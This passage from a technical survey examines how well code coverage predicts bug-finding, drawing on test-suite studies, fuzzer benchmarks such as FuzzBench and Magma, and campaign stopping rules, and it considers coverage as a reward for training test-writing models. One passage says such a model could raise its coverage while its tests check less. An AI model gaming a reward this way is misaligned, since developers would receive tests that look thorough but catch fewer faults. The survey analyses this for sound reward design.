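But choosing tests by coverage stopped working much sooner than choosing them by mutants. When no remaining test could add coverage, mutants could still be used to find useful tests. The best method overall was to choose by coverage first and then switch to mutants. When suites that caught a fault were reduced to smaller ones, most that kept their full mutation score still caught the fault, but those that kept only their full coverage were substantially less likely to.

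Developers wrote all of these tests, choosing what code to call and what results to expect. The experiment shows that coverage helps to choose among competent tests. It did not include new tests written to raise coverage, so it doesn't show whether such tests would be equally good at catching faults.

### Real faults that add no coverage

In 2024, Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined how often a test that catches a real fault also raises coverage. In *Assessing Effectiveness of Test Suites*, they took 361 faults from Defects4J and, for each one, compared the developers' full suite with the same suite minus the tests that expose the fault. Only the full suite catches the fault, so a good measure should give it a higher score.

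Adding the tests that caught a fault raised mutation score in 80% of cases, branch coverage in 61% and statement coverage in 53%, averaged over 15 projects. In about four cases in ten, those tests took no branch that the other tests had missed, so a reward for new branch coverage would have been zero for them. For 49 of the faults, none of the study's seven measures improved, and five of the seven were forms of mutation score.

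The researchers also compared suites of equal size, by removing the same number of other tests at random instead of using the full suite. The suite that could still catch the fault had higher branch coverage in 53% of cases and higher statement coverage in 44%. The tests that catch a fault therefore often contribute no more coverage than tests that don't. Ties were counted as failures, so the 44% figure does not mean that statement coverage did worse than chance.

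When Zhang and colleagues used mutants instead of real faults to decide which suite was better, the figures rose to 76% for branch coverage and 66% for statement coverage. This supports the suspicion that mutant-based studies, including both from 2014, overstate how well coverage predicts fault detection.

### Code that tests run but do not check

Tests with high coverage can also miss faults because coverage doesn't account for assertions. The clearest case is a pseudo-tested method, one that the tests run but that still passes them all when its whole body is removed. If the only test of the ticket function uses a member aged 70 and checks that nothing crashes, it covers every line, but a version that always returns zero would also pass.

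Niedermayr and colleagues introduced the term "pseudo-tested" in 2016 for methods that tests run but whose bodies can be removed without making any test fail. They removed method bodies in open-source Java projects and found pseudo-tested methods to be much more common with system tests, which run large parts of a program at once, than with unit tests, which call small pieces directly. A system test can cover thousands of lines and make only a single check at the end.

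Inozemtseva and Holmes's data show a similar pattern for HSQLDB. The suites with more coverage killed more mutants in total but a smaller share of the mutants in the code they ran. A reward based on coverage alone would favour those suites.

Better assertions would not fix every case. Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read passwords and private keys from a server's memory. The faulty code copied the number of bytes stated in an incoming message without checking that the message contained that many. Groce and colleagues observe that tests can run this code and everything around it any number of times without exposing the bug, as long as every message gives its true length. To find it, a test must send a false length, and something must detect that the program has read too far. Mutants do not seem to help much in this case either.

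### Suites from test generators

Coverage can seem better at predicting which suite catches more faults than it really is when a generator writes the tests. Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison using tests from EvoSuite, a tool that searches for tests with high coverage. For the 123 of 361 faults that these tests exposed, branch coverage was higher for the better suite 96% of the time, up from 61% with the developers' tests. But EvoSuite discards tests that add nothing to the coverage it targets, so removing almost any remaining test lowers coverage, whether or not that test catches a fault. The 96% also excludes the 238 faults that EvoSuite's tests did not expose.

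Groce and colleagues tested this more directly, using real faults in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each of two versions of the engine, they produced 192 suites by running a random test generator for 30 minutes per suite. Suites with more branch coverage tended to find more faults, with Pearson correlations of 0.31 and 0.36.

Half of the suites, however, came from the ordinary generator and half from a modified one that varies the mix of language features from test to test. The modified generator usually covered more code and found more faults. Within each generator's suites, the correlation disappeared in three of the four groups and was 0.29 in the other. Coverage was therefore useful for comparing the two generators, but mostly not for identifying which of one generator's suites had found more faults.

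Groce and colleagues argue that this is good enough for comparing testing methods, since suites from one generator differ only by luck. It is less reassuring for training, because GRPO depends on the reward being higher for the better outputs of a single model. If coverage differences within a group are mostly due to luck, the updates will favour tests that are no better at finding faults.

The SpiderMonkey result may exaggerate this problem. All the suites for the older version covered between about 13,700 and 14,050 branches, a range of less than 3%, and the invented example above shows how a narrow range can hide a real effect. The tests a model generates can differ far more in coverage, especially early in training, when one test may stop at the first error while another runs half the program. Coverage is then more likely to separate good tests from bad ones. As the model improves and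 its tests reach similar amounts of code, the remaining differences in coverage are probably less useful for predicting which test will catch a fault.

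## Experiments that rank fuzzers by coverage and by bugs

Fuzzing allows a more direct test of coverage than ordinary test suites do. Researchers can run several fuzzers on the same programs for the same time, rank them once by coverage and once by the bugs they find, and check whether the two rankings match. This only works if the rankings are reliable, and few experiments published before 2018 produced reliable rankings.

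Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, examined 32 papers that proposed improvements to fuzzers and found problems in the experiments of every one. Nearly three-fifths seemed to compare single runs, although a fuzzer's results vary by chance. Klees and colleagues ran AFL and AFLFast, a research fuzzer built on AFL, 30 times each on nm, a tool that lists the symbols in a compiled program. One AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800, but the medians over 30 runs were 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast. The seed file also affected the results. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs in nm when it started from an empty file, but only 24 from a small non-empty one, compared with 23 for AFL.

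Most of the papers counted crashing inputs instead of bugs, after removing apparent duplicates. AFL, for example, treats a crash as new if it uses an edge that no earlier crash used, or misses one that all earlier crashes used. On cxxfilt, which decodes the names of C++ functions, this rule left 57,142 "unique" crashes. Klees and colleagues ran them all on 812 versions of the program to find the change that stopped each crash, and traced all but about a hundred to nine bug fixes. AFLFast had found far more unique crashes than AFL, but its lead in actual bugs could have been due to chance (p = 0.066, the probability of a difference at least this large between equally good fuzzers).

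Fourteen of the 32 papers measured coverage. Klees and colleagues accepted it only as a secondary measure, because a large gain in coverage might bring a negligible gain in bugs found. Their evidence came from Inozemtseva and Holmes's study of ordinary test suites, since nobody had yet checked this relationship on fuzzers. They advised researchers to repeat every run, use statistical tests, fuzz for at least 24 hours and count real bugs where possible.

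### FuzzBench and Magma

Two public benchmarks make such experiments much easier. FuzzBench, run by Google, gives every fuzzer the same programs, seeds and time. The programs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes hundreds of open-source projects. FuzzBench mainly ranks fuzzers by coverage, which it measures by replaying each fuzzer's saved inputs on a separate copy of the program. Researchers can also use it to count bugs, but they then have to work out which crashes share a cause.

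To build Magma, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues undid old bug fixes in recent versions of programs such as SQLite and PHP (*The Impact of Magma*, 2026). Beside each restored bug they placed a small check, called a canary, that records when an input reaches the faulty code and when it also meets the condition that triggers the fault.

Fuzzers reach many bugs without triggering them. In 24-hour campaigns on the latest version of Magma, AFL++, Honggfuzz and libFuzzer together reached 77 of the 127 bugs but triggered only 43. For the other 34, at least one fuzzer covered the faulty code without triggering the bug. The gap was widest among 57 bugs carried over from older versions of the benchmark. The fuzzers reached 91% of these and triggered 34%.

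Known bugs are easy to count, but they can bias a comparison. A fuzzer that helped find some of them will look better than it is, and one that is good at finding unknown bugs will look worse. Several old bugs in one version of a program can also hide each other.

### High correlation, moderate agreement

To avoid these biases, Böhme and two Google researchers, László Szekeres and Jonathan Metzman, counted whatever bugs the fuzzers found. Their 2022 experiment ran ten fuzzers on 24 C programs in FuzzBench, with 20 campaigns of 23 hours for each pairing of fuzzer and program, or about 13 years of processor time. They picked the programs at random from versions known to contain unusually many bugs, because most versions contain none that a fuzzer can find in a day. The fuzzers still found no bugs in seven of the 24 programs.

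The campaigns produced 341,595 bug reports. Software grouped these into 409 apparent bugs by error type and the last three functions called before the error. Two engineers then compared the groups by hand and reduced them to 235 distinct bugs.

For each fuzzer on each program, the researchers recorded average coverage and the average number of bugs found at 15-minute intervals, then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the two rose together. This correlation is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The correlation averaged 0.91 and was above 0.8 for all but one of the 17 programs in which the fuzzers found bugs.

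The average correlation of 0.91 between branches covered and bugs found is weaker support for coverage than it seems, because neither total can fall during a campaign. The correlation therefore cannot be negative, and anything else that grows steadily, such as electricity use, would also correlate strongly with bugs found. Counting paths instead of branches gave the same average, although path counts were clearly worse at ranking fuzzers.

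An invented example with three fuzzers on one program shows how far correlation over time can differ from agreement about which fuzzer is best.

| Fuzzer | After 1 hour | After 6 hours | After 23 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 branches, 1 bug | 5,400 branches, 2 bugs | 5,600 branches, 3 bugs |
| B | 4,800 branches, 2 bugs | 5,100 branches, 4 bugs | 5,300 branches, 5 bugs |
| C | 4,500 branches, 3 bugs | 4,700 branches, 5 bugs | 4,900 branches, 7 bugs |

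Along each row, coverage and bugs rise together and the correlation is 1. Down each column, the fuzzer with the most coverage has found the fewest bugs. Agreement between two rankings, if neither has ties, is

agreement = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of fuzzers and *d* is the difference between a fuzzer's two ranks. In every column the differences are 2, 0 and 2, so the agreement is 1 − 48/24 = −1.

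The real fuzzers were between these extremes. When Böhme's team ranked the ten fuzzers on each program by coverage and by bugs, the two rankings had an agreement of 0.38 after one hour and 0.50 after 23 hours. With ten fuzzers, an agreement of 0.50 means that a fuzzer's two ranks typically differ by about three places.

Rankings treat a tiny difference like a large one, so the team also compared the fuzzers two at a time. For each pair, they took the programs on which the fuzzers differed significantly in both coverage and bugs, and checked whether the same fuzzer won on both. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

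κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of programs on which the two results agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Difference required to be significant | Kappa | Programs with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and bugs, p ≤ 0.05 | 0.53 | 11% |
| Coverage and bugs, p ≤ 0.001 | 0.33 | 14% |
| Coverage and bugs, p ≤ 0.0001 | 0.87 | 4% |
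| Coverage only, p ≤ 0.0001 | 0.39 | 18% |

Across all the measures tested, coverage and bug-finding results usually conflicted on 10% to 20% of programs. Agreement was strong only when the differences in coverage and bug-finding both met the strictest threshold. Only 11 of the 45 fuzzer pairs met it on at least three programs, the minimum needed to count. Kappa, the measure of agreement, also fell before it rose to 0.87 as the threshold tightened, so part of that value may be luck.

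The last row applies to people who rely on coverage because their fuzzers have found no bugs. They can check that a difference in coverage is real, but they have no bug counts to compare it with. In this experiment, the fuzzer with clearly better coverage found fewer bugs on almost one program in five.

Some of these conflicts may come from the bug counts. Böhme's team also ranked the fuzzers by how quickly they found their first bug, and that ranking agreed with the ranking by number of bugs at only 0.67. The 0.50 for coverage is weaker evidence against it when even two measures of bug-finding agree no better than that. The team recommended reporting both coverage and bugs when comparing fuzzers. They still considered coverage an excellent goal for a fuzzer during a run, since bugs are too rare to guide it.

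### How well one bug ranking predicts another

Four years later, *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, again including Böhme, July 2026) used a method psychologists use to check questionnaires to measure how noisy bug rankings are. If a questionnaire measures one trait reliably, people who score high on half of the questions should also score high on the other half. Likewise, a good benchmark should rank fuzzers similarly on any two halves of its programs. The paper calls this property concordance.

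To calculate it, the researchers divide the benchmark at random into halves *B*₁ and *B*₂, rank the fuzzers on each half by their average rank across its programs, and measure the agreement. They repeat this for up to 10,000 different splits and take the mean:

concordance of *m* = mean of agreement(ranking by *m* on *B*₁, ranking by *m* on *B*₂)

Here *m* is either coverage or bugs. To find out how well coverage predicts bugs, they rank by coverage on one half and by bugs on the other:

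coverage-to-bugs agreement = mean of agreement(ranking by coverage on *B*₁, ranking by bugs on *B*₂)

The FuzzBench experiment reused the 2022 data, with nine fuzzers and 16 harnesses. The Magma experiment ran eight fuzzers on 18 harnesses, again with 20 campaigns of 23 hours each, and added a way to record coverage.

| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
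| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, a coverage ranking predicted which fuzzers would find the most bugs in other programs much better than a bug ranking did. On Magma, the two predicted this about equally well. A fuzzer that ranked first for bugs on half of the FuzzBench programs often ranked fourth to sixth on the other half. So the only moderate agreement between coverage and bug rankings in 2022 was at least partly due to unreliable bug rankings.

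Bug rankings are noisier because each program contributes little information. A campaign covers thousands of branches but may find only one or two bugs, and each may depend on a very specific input. Magma's programs contain more known bugs, which probably explains its higher concordance for bugs. Madadi and colleagues also found that coverage rankings settle much sooner. On FuzzBench, the coverage ranking reached 0.9 agreement with its final order within one hour, while the bug ranking took 21 hours to reach the same level.

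The result for Magma may depend largely on the difference between strong and weak fuzzers. In the coverage rankings, AFL++, Honggfuzz, MOPT and SymCC were consistently the top four of the eight fuzzers. If two rankings always put the right fuzzers in the top and bottom halves but ordered them at random within each half, their average agreement would be 0.76, almost as high as the 0.78 measured for coverage. Magma is therefore good evidence that coverage can separate strong fuzzers from weak ones, but not that it can put similar fuzzers in the right order.

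### Correcting for the noise

Noise in two rankings lowers the agreement between them, even if both reflect the same underlying quality. Charles Spearman, who devised the rank correlation, also proposed a correction for this. It divides the observed agreement by the highest value that the noise would allow, which is the square root of the two concordances multiplied together. Madadi and colleagues did not apply it, but their figures are enough to do so:

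- **FuzzBench:** 0.634 / √(0.843 × 0.373) ≈ 1.13
- **Magma:** 0.613 / √(0.781 × 0.603) ≈ 0.89

A true correlation cannot be greater than 1, so either at least one of the FuzzBench estimates is inaccurate or the noise does not behave as the formula assumes. The most likely source of the problem is the concordance for bugs. If it were 0.48 instead of 0.37, the corrected figure would be 1.00. An error of that size would be unsurprising with only nine fuzzers and 16 harnesses, and drawing more splits would not remove it, because every split reuses the same fuzzers and harnesses. The Magma figure is also uncertain. Both results suggest that, with enough programs, ranking these fuzzers by coverage and by bugs would give much the same order.

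However, the correction treats every difference between programs as noise, even though some are real. One fuzzer may be better at finding bugs in video decoders and another in PDF readers. Averaging over many programs hides this, but a developer testing one video decoder needs to know it.

Agreement is much lower when each ranking uses only one harness. On FuzzBench, agreement was 0.16 between the coverage ranking on one harness and the bug ranking on another, and 0.07 between two bug rankings. On Magma, the figures were 0.19 and 0.18. All four are well below the 0.50 that Böhme's team found when they measured coverage and bugs on the same program. Coverage is therefore a better guide to bugs when both are measured on the same program, though still only a moderate one.

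### Programs, seeds and measurement errors

The choice of programs and seeds can also change which fuzzer gets the most coverage. In *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, for example, Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2022) ran four fuzzers on lcms, a colour-management library, first with seeds that libFuzzer had generated in earlier campaigns and then with seeds from AFL.

| Rank by coverage | Seeds from libFuzzer | Seeds from AFL |
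|---|---|---|
| 1 | AFL++ | Entropic |
| 2 | Entropic | libFuzzer |
| 3 | AFL | AFL++ |
| 4 | libFuzzer | AFL |

With libFuzzer's seeds, a random AFL run had an 85% chance of beating a random libFuzzer run, but the chance fell below 1% with AFL's seeds. This is probably because a fuzzer's own old inputs already cover most of the code it can easily reach, so it has less new code left to reach.

Wolff and colleagues then ran the same four fuzzers on 11 programs, 24 times each for 24 hours, with a different random selection of seeds each time. AFL++ ranked higher on larger programs and libFuzzer ranked lower, each shifting by about one place out of four between the smallest program and the largest. Seeds that already covered a lot of code raised AFL's ranking and lowered libFuzzer's. But the effects varied between programs. Higher initial coverage helped AFL++ against Entropic on a JPEG library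 and hurt it on a library that captures network traffic. A benchmark of mostly small programs could therefore favour a different fuzzer from a benchmark of large ones, even if both measured coverage perfectly.

*The Things That Count* (Holl, Weiß and Borgolte, February 2026) reports problems at every stage of FuzzBench's coverage measurement. To save time, the compiler's counting code calculates how often a condition was false by subtracting the number of times it was true from the number of times the program checked it. In SQLite, two threads sometimes update a counter at the same time and lose a count. In one case the subtraction became 1,534 − 1,535, and the software recorded the result, −1, as about 18 quintillion executions of the branch. This kind of error can mark a branch as covered when it never ran.

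The way branches are counted can also change which fuzzer ranks first. C++ programmers often write one template from which the compiler makes several versions of a function, and FuzzBench merges these versions when it counts branches. On HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display, this put the newer fuzzer LibAFL ahead of AFL++, with a median of 11,073 branches to 10,920. When Holl and colleagues counted every version separately, AFL++ had 21,044 and LibAFL 21,042.5, which is effectively a tie. Honggfuzz came last by a wide margin under both counts. These preliminary results come from three of FuzzBench's 23 programs, so it isn't yet clear how many published rankings would change if counting errors like this one were fixed.

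Chance alone can also reorder similar fuzzers. Zhang, Malmain and colleagues, in *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing* (2026), found nine FuzzBench experiments from spring 2021 that compared the same versions of 11 fuzzers on the same 22 programs. Only one program, the image library libpng, had the same coverage ranking in all nine. In one case, the second-best fuzzer dropped to ninth when the experiment was repeated on another day. On the download tool curl, Honggfuzz beat AFL++ on 25 May and lost to it on 29 May. Their average coverage over all nine experiments differed by five code regions out of nearly 18,000.

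Giving two runs the same random numbers does not solve this. AFL++ prioritizes inputs that run quickly, so a tiny delay on a busy computer can change which input it mutates next, and the runs then diverge. In one program, a system call that occasionally failed made AFL++ keep an input in some runs and discard it in others.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate how many runs of each fuzzer a researcher needs to detect an improvement reliably:

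*n* ≈ 1.80 / (Φ(*P* / (√2 × *CV*)) − ½)²

*P* is the percentage improvement, *CV* is the standard deviation between runs as a percentage of the average, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. If coverage varies by 5% between runs, detecting a 5% improvement takes about 27 runs and detecting a 1% improvement takes about 570. The usual 20 runs were enough for about 55% of the fuzzer pairs in the 2021 data.

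These results are consistent with the high concordance of coverage in Madadi's experiments. Madadi and colleagues averaged ranks over eight or nine harnesses, which removes much of the effect of chance, while Zhang and colleagues looked at one program at a time and counted any change in the order of 11 fuzzers. Many of those changes were swaps between fuzzers with nearly equal coverage. On a small part of systemd, for example, AFL, AFLFast and AFL++ each covered 640 regions on average, and Honggfuzz covered 639.

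Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, model a fuzzing campaign as a random process and propose replacing both measures with the long-run share of inputs that trigger a bug. This share has a clear mathematical definition, but a fuzzer can raise its score by hitting the same bug repeatedly. In the cxxfilt experiment of Klees and colleagues, three bugs accounted for 98% of the crashing inputs, so a fuzzer could score very well by finding just those three.

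### Similar tools with the same oracle

Six of the nine fuzzers in the FuzzBench data that Madadi and colleagues used are versions of AFL, and almost all of the fuzzers on both benchmarks use coverage to decide which inputs to keep. The rankings therefore mostly compare different ways of pursuing coverage, and they provide little evidence about tools like AFLGo, which deliberately give up coverage to concentrate on suspicious code.

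These experiments also compare whole tools, with each result averaged over 20 campaigns and usually over many programs. A reward in training compares individual outputs of one model, often for a single program, which is closer to the comparisons where agreement was lowest. The programs are all written in C or C++, and the researchers chose many of them because they were known to contain bugs. Campaigns of 23 hours are too short to show which fuzzer would find more bugs after months of testing.

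All the fuzzers in a comparison also had the same oracle, which was a set of sanitizers in the 2022 experiment and the canaries in Magma. A fuzzer could not gain coverage by checking less, so any difference in bugs found came from the inputs it generated. A model that writes unit tests chooses both the inputs and the assertions, so it can raise its coverage while its tests get worse at detecting errors.

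## What long campaigns find after coverage levels off

In theory, bugs may run out when coverage levels off, in which case a coverage reward stops being useful at about the right time. But bugs may also keep appearing long afterwards, and then the reward stops separating good tests from bad ones while there are still many bugs left to find.

### Random testing of Eiffel classes

*Is Branch Coverage a Good Measure of Testing Effectiveness?* (Wei, Meyer and Oriol, 2010) tracked branch coverage and bugs over long runs of random testing with AutoTest, a tool for programs written in Eiffel. AutoTest creates objects such as lists, calls their routines with largely random arguments, and keeps the resulting objects in a pool for later calls.

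Eiffel programmers can attach a contract to each routine, stating what must be true before and after a call. AutoTest uses the contracts as its oracle and reports a bug if a routine receives acceptable inputs but its result breaks the contract. This can catch many errors that cause no crash. A contract that required a price of 10 from age 65 would expose the museum ticket bug as soon as AutoTest tried a non-member aged 65.

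According to Böhme, AutoTest found more than half of the bugs in the last two thirds of testing, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%. Bug-finding also slowed in that period, but far less than coverage growth did. AutoTest found bugs at more than half its earlier rate, while coverage grew at about a forty-fifth of its earlier rate.

Meyer (2017), in *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich*, describes running AutoTest day and night on about a dozen servers to test classes from EiffelBase, a widely used library. The researchers often chose older versions with real faults that developers had since corrected, and they planted none themselves. AutoTest quickly reached high coverage on every class, sometimes 100%, and on most classes it kept finding bugs after that.

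The pool of objects probably explains some of the late discoveries. A very long list exists only after many insertions, so a fault that requires such a list will appear late even if AutoTest covered every branch of the list code in the first few minutes.

The result may not carry over fully to ordinary fuzzing. AutoTest works best on self-contained classes, where random calls can reach almost all the code, whereas a fuzzer working on a video decoder may never get near 90% coverage. Contracts also reveal faults that a sanitizer would miss, which leaves more to find in covered code. Some of the faults may have been in the contracts rather than the code, since an earlier study by Meyer's group traced a substantial proportion of contract violations to mistakes in the contracts.

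Meyer concludes that the best predictor of remaining bugs is the record of bugs found so far. In *The Search for the Laws of Automatic Random Testing*, Furia, Meyer and colleagues (2012) looked for a general law for estimating remaining bugs from that record. Five years later, Meyer wrote that this research had brought them closer to a usable formula but more work was needed.

### The first 15 minutes of a 23-hour campaign

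The 2022 FuzzBench experiment measured coverage on larger C programs every 15 minutes. By the first measurement, the fuzzers had already covered most of the branches they would cover in 23 hours. The remaining gains varied between programs. In Böhme's plots, average coverage on one program rose about 3% over the rest of the day, from roughly 43,600 to 44,800 branches, while on a couple of others it roughly doubled.

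Much of the early coverage recorded in the first measurement came from the seed corpus. Every campaign started with files from developers and earlier fuzzing that already covered much of the program.

After that, bugs seemed to increase exponentially with coverage, so that each further batch of branches multiplied the number of bugs by about the same factor. It would be easy to conclude that the last few branches are especially rich in bugs. But the same curve would appear even if none of the bugs were in newly covered code. Suppose that coverage grows with the logarithm of time *t*, as it does on most programs, and that every remaining bug is so rare that the chance of having found it is roughly proportional to time. Then

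coverage ≈ *a* + *b* ln *t*

bugs ≈ *k* *t* = *k* exp((coverage − *a*)/*b*)

where *a*, *b* and *k* are constants for the program. If coverage gains 100 branches each time the running time grows tenfold, each further 100 branches will coincide with ten times as many bugs. The approximation works only while each bug is still unlikely to have appeared. That is plausible here, because on most of the programs the average campaign had found about one bug or fewer.

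The other explanation is that late branches lie deep in little-tested code, and that this code has more faults. If so, rewarding a model for reaching those branches will help it find bugs. But if late branches only reflect how long the fuzzer has been running, a model could learn to reach them sooner without finding more bugs. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to record whether each late bug was in code that the fuzzer had only just covered.

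Both probably happen. In Magma, for instance, fuzzers reached some bugs without triggering them, and those bugs could only be found later in code that was already covered.

### Stopping a campaign when coverage stops growing

Testers usually stop a campaign when the number of crashes or the amount of covered code has not grown for some time. Lipp, Elsner and colleagues (2023), in *Green Fuzzing*, define such a rule by a measure *S*, a waiting period *δ* and a tolerance *ε*. The campaign stops at time *t* if

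*S*(*t*) − *S*(*t* − *δ*) ≤ *ε*

For example, *S* might be the number of functions covered, with a waiting period of four hours and a tolerance of zero. The campaign then stops after four hours without a new function.

Three of their examples show how differently coverage and bugs can behave, even for similar programs. Each is an average over 20 campaigns of 24 hours.

- The fuzzer AFLSmart found all its bugs in nm within about 16 hours, and function coverage levelled off at around the same time. Crashes kept accumulating for another seven hours without revealing a new bug.
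- On size, a tool that reports how large the parts of a compiled program are, AFLSmart found its last bug after about seven and a half hours. Function coverage kept growing for another eleven and a half.
- FairFuzz, another fuzzer based on AFL, triggered no crash in size for almost 18 hours. Function coverage grew steadily during that time, until the fuzzer reached the faulty code.

For FairFuzz, coverage was a better guide than past bugs. A tester who followed Meyer's advice and judged FairFuzz by the bugs it had already found would have given up long before it found its first one.

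Lipp and colleagues wanted to stop campaigns sooner by ignoring new coverage in code that is unlikely to contain a vulnerability. They trained classifiers on about 44,000 functions, 121 of them known to be vulnerable, using features such as length, complexity and warnings from source code analysis tools. Their rule stops a campaign that has gone a set time without reaching a new function flagged by the classifier. They tested waiting times of two to eight hours on 1,280 campaigns, covering eight programs and eight fuzzers.

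The rule stopped campaigns an average of 4.1 hours earlier than waiting for crashes to level off would have. Of the 1,020 campaigns that triggered a bug, 11.5% missed at least one bug because they stopped earlier, and 4.3% found at least one more because they ran longer.

Compared with waiting for ordinary function coverage to level off, the rule lost bugs in only 5.7% of campaigns. It saved an average of 1.7 hours in campaigns that lost no bugs and 9.6 hours in those that did, or about 2.2 hours overall. Lipp and colleagues give a higher figure in their summary, 4.8 to 9.6 hours, but that range describes many of the pairings of fuzzer and program, not the average campaign.

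The researchers measured these losses by comparing one stopping time with another, not with the full 24 hours, so the losses do not measure how many bugs appear after coverage levels off. If their rule stopped a campaign at hour 8 and the ordinary coverage rule stopped it at hour 13, they counted a bug found at hour 10 as lost but ignored one found at hour 20.

The researchers also gave the classifier an advantage by using the locations of the bugs to tune it. For each program, they picked the version that flagged at least 90% of the functions with bugs and as few others as possible. They argue that a project could instead tune the classifier on older versions of its own code.

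### New harnesses for heavily fuzzed projects

Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes projects for years instead of hours. Lipp and colleagues report that it found more than 40,500 bugs in 650 projects over seven years. That total doesn't show how many bugs were found while coverage was flat, because developers keep changing their projects, and new code adds both branches and faults.

Better evidence comes from projects where Google changed the harness. A harness determines which parts of a program the fuzzer can exercise. If the harness only calls an image library's decoder, no input will reach the encoder, however long the campaign lasts.

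In August 2023, Google began using language models to write more harnesses for OSS-Fuzz projects. The model receives a function's source code and examples of how other code uses it, then drafts a harness. It fixes any compiler errors, runs the harness briefly to look for obvious mistakes, and helps sort the crashes from a longer run.

The trial runs matter because a harness can fail for reasons unrelated to bugs in the library. One harness for the database SQLite crashed because it tried to open a value in a table that did not exist, and the model fixed it by adding a command to create the table. Another harness, for the compression library Snappy, triggered an AddressSanitizer error by freeing memory that the library was still using.

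By November 2024, the new harnesses had added more than 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 projects, according to Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024). In the most extreme case, a project's coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The harnesses also found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One, in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and Google believes the existing harnesses could not have found it.

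This is good evidence that a project can stop yielding bugs because of its harness, even when bugs remain. It also suggests that newly covered code is worth testing, although the yield was modest. Even if all 26 vulnerabilities were in newly covered code, that would be about one per 14,000 lines. Google expected to find more in the same results because people still had to check the crashes.

At least one of the 26 vulnerabilities was in code that fuzzers had already been testing. A new harness found it in cJSON, a JSON parsing library, even though a human-written harness already fuzzed the same function. Google points out that different flags and configurations can trigger different behaviour in the same lines. A reward for new line coverage might have given the new harness little or nothing.

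### A faulty line that tests had run five million times

By 2026, language models could also find vulnerabilities by reading and reasoning about code, without having to find the right input by chance. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that FFmpeg's developers thanked Anthropic for working patches.

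Five million inputs is not many for a fuzzer, which would get through them in under an hour at the speed of AFL's run on libjpeg-turbo. If the five million runs of the FFmpeg line had been independent, the 95% bound of 3/*n* would put the chance of an input that reaches the line triggering the fault below about 1 in 1.7 million.

The FFmpeg bug shows that heavily tested lines can hide serious faults, but not how often they do. Anthropic picked it as a striking example, and nobody has counted how many lines with millions of runs have no fault. A coverage reward would have credited only the first of that line's five million runs.

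### Three causes of a plateau

Coverage can stop growing because the tests have reached all the code they could ever reach, because the generator almost never produces the inputs needed to reach more code, or because the harness cannot get to the rest of the program. The ticket function can illustrate all three causes.

| Cause | Example | Is coverage still useful? |
|---|---|---|
| No reachable code left | The tests already cover all six edges. | No. A test with a non-member aged 65 adds no coverage, although it triggers the bug. |
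| Stuck generator | Membership requires a valid 12-digit number, which random input almost never contains. | Yes. A generator that learns to write valid numbers will reach line 7 and gain coverage. |
| Limited harness | The harness always passes 0 for membership. | Only for choosing between harnesses. No input can reach line 7 through this one. |

Once all reachable code has been covered, further tests add no coverage, however good they are. The clearest case is the Eiffel classes on which AutoTest reached 100%. In a blog post on fuzzer saturation, the computer scientist Regehr explains that gaps in coverage hint that a fuzzer may be missing bugs in code it can't reach. The remaining bugs are hard to pursue because there is usually no such hint when the fuzzer can reach a bug but is very unlikely to trigger it, and adjusting the fuzzer's probabilities is often little better than guesswork.

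A stuck generator is the most promising case for a coverage reward, because any new coverage shows that the generator has learned something, but the first success is hard to get. *CODAMOSA* (Lemieux, Inala and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model for this. It starts with a conventional search, which mutates test cases for Python code and keeps those that help to raise coverage. When coverage stalls, it prompts Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, to write example tests for functions that the search has barely covered. It then resumes mutating, using the model's tests as new starting points.

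Lemieux and colleagues compared the combination of Codex and search with the search alone on 486 Python modules. The combination's coverage was significantly higher on 173 modules and significantly lower on 10. Compared with Codex alone, it was higher on 279 and lower on 4. The combination worked better because Codex could supply a plausible first call to a function, such as one with a correctly formatted date, and the search could then try many variations with little computation.

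On the other 303 modules, adding Codex did not significantly change the coverage the search achieved. Some of those modules may have had no reachable code left to cover, and on others Codex may also have failed to reach the remaining code. The comparison measured only coverage, so it does not show how many additional bugs the new tests would find.

Google's results show how a harness can limit coverage. One project went from 77 covered lines to 5,434 with a new harness, and more training on inputs could not have achieved that if the old harness never called the rest of the code. Coverage was still useful for judging the new harnesses, because they differed in how much code they could reach. A model that writes unit tests can often get past this limit, because it chooses which functions to call as well as what to pass to them.

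All three causes produce the same flat curve, so a tester has to change something to tell them apart. If inputs from another source raise coverage through the same harness, the generator was stuck. If only a new harness raises it, the old harness was limiting coverage. If neither helps, there may be no reachable code left, or the new inputs and harnesses may not have been good enough.

The campaigns of Liyanage and colleagues showed that ordinary fuzzing seldom covers all reachable code within a week. But a competent model may cover every branch of a small function on its first attempt. If all the tests in a GRPO group do so, their coverage rewards are equal, and the model gets no signal about which tests would catch a fault.

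## Experiments that train fuzzers with a coverage reward

A coverage reward is uninformative when nothing a model tries reaches new code. Researchers ran into this problem in 2018 in early experiments that trained fuzzers with reinforcement learning.

### Learning which mutation or seed to choose

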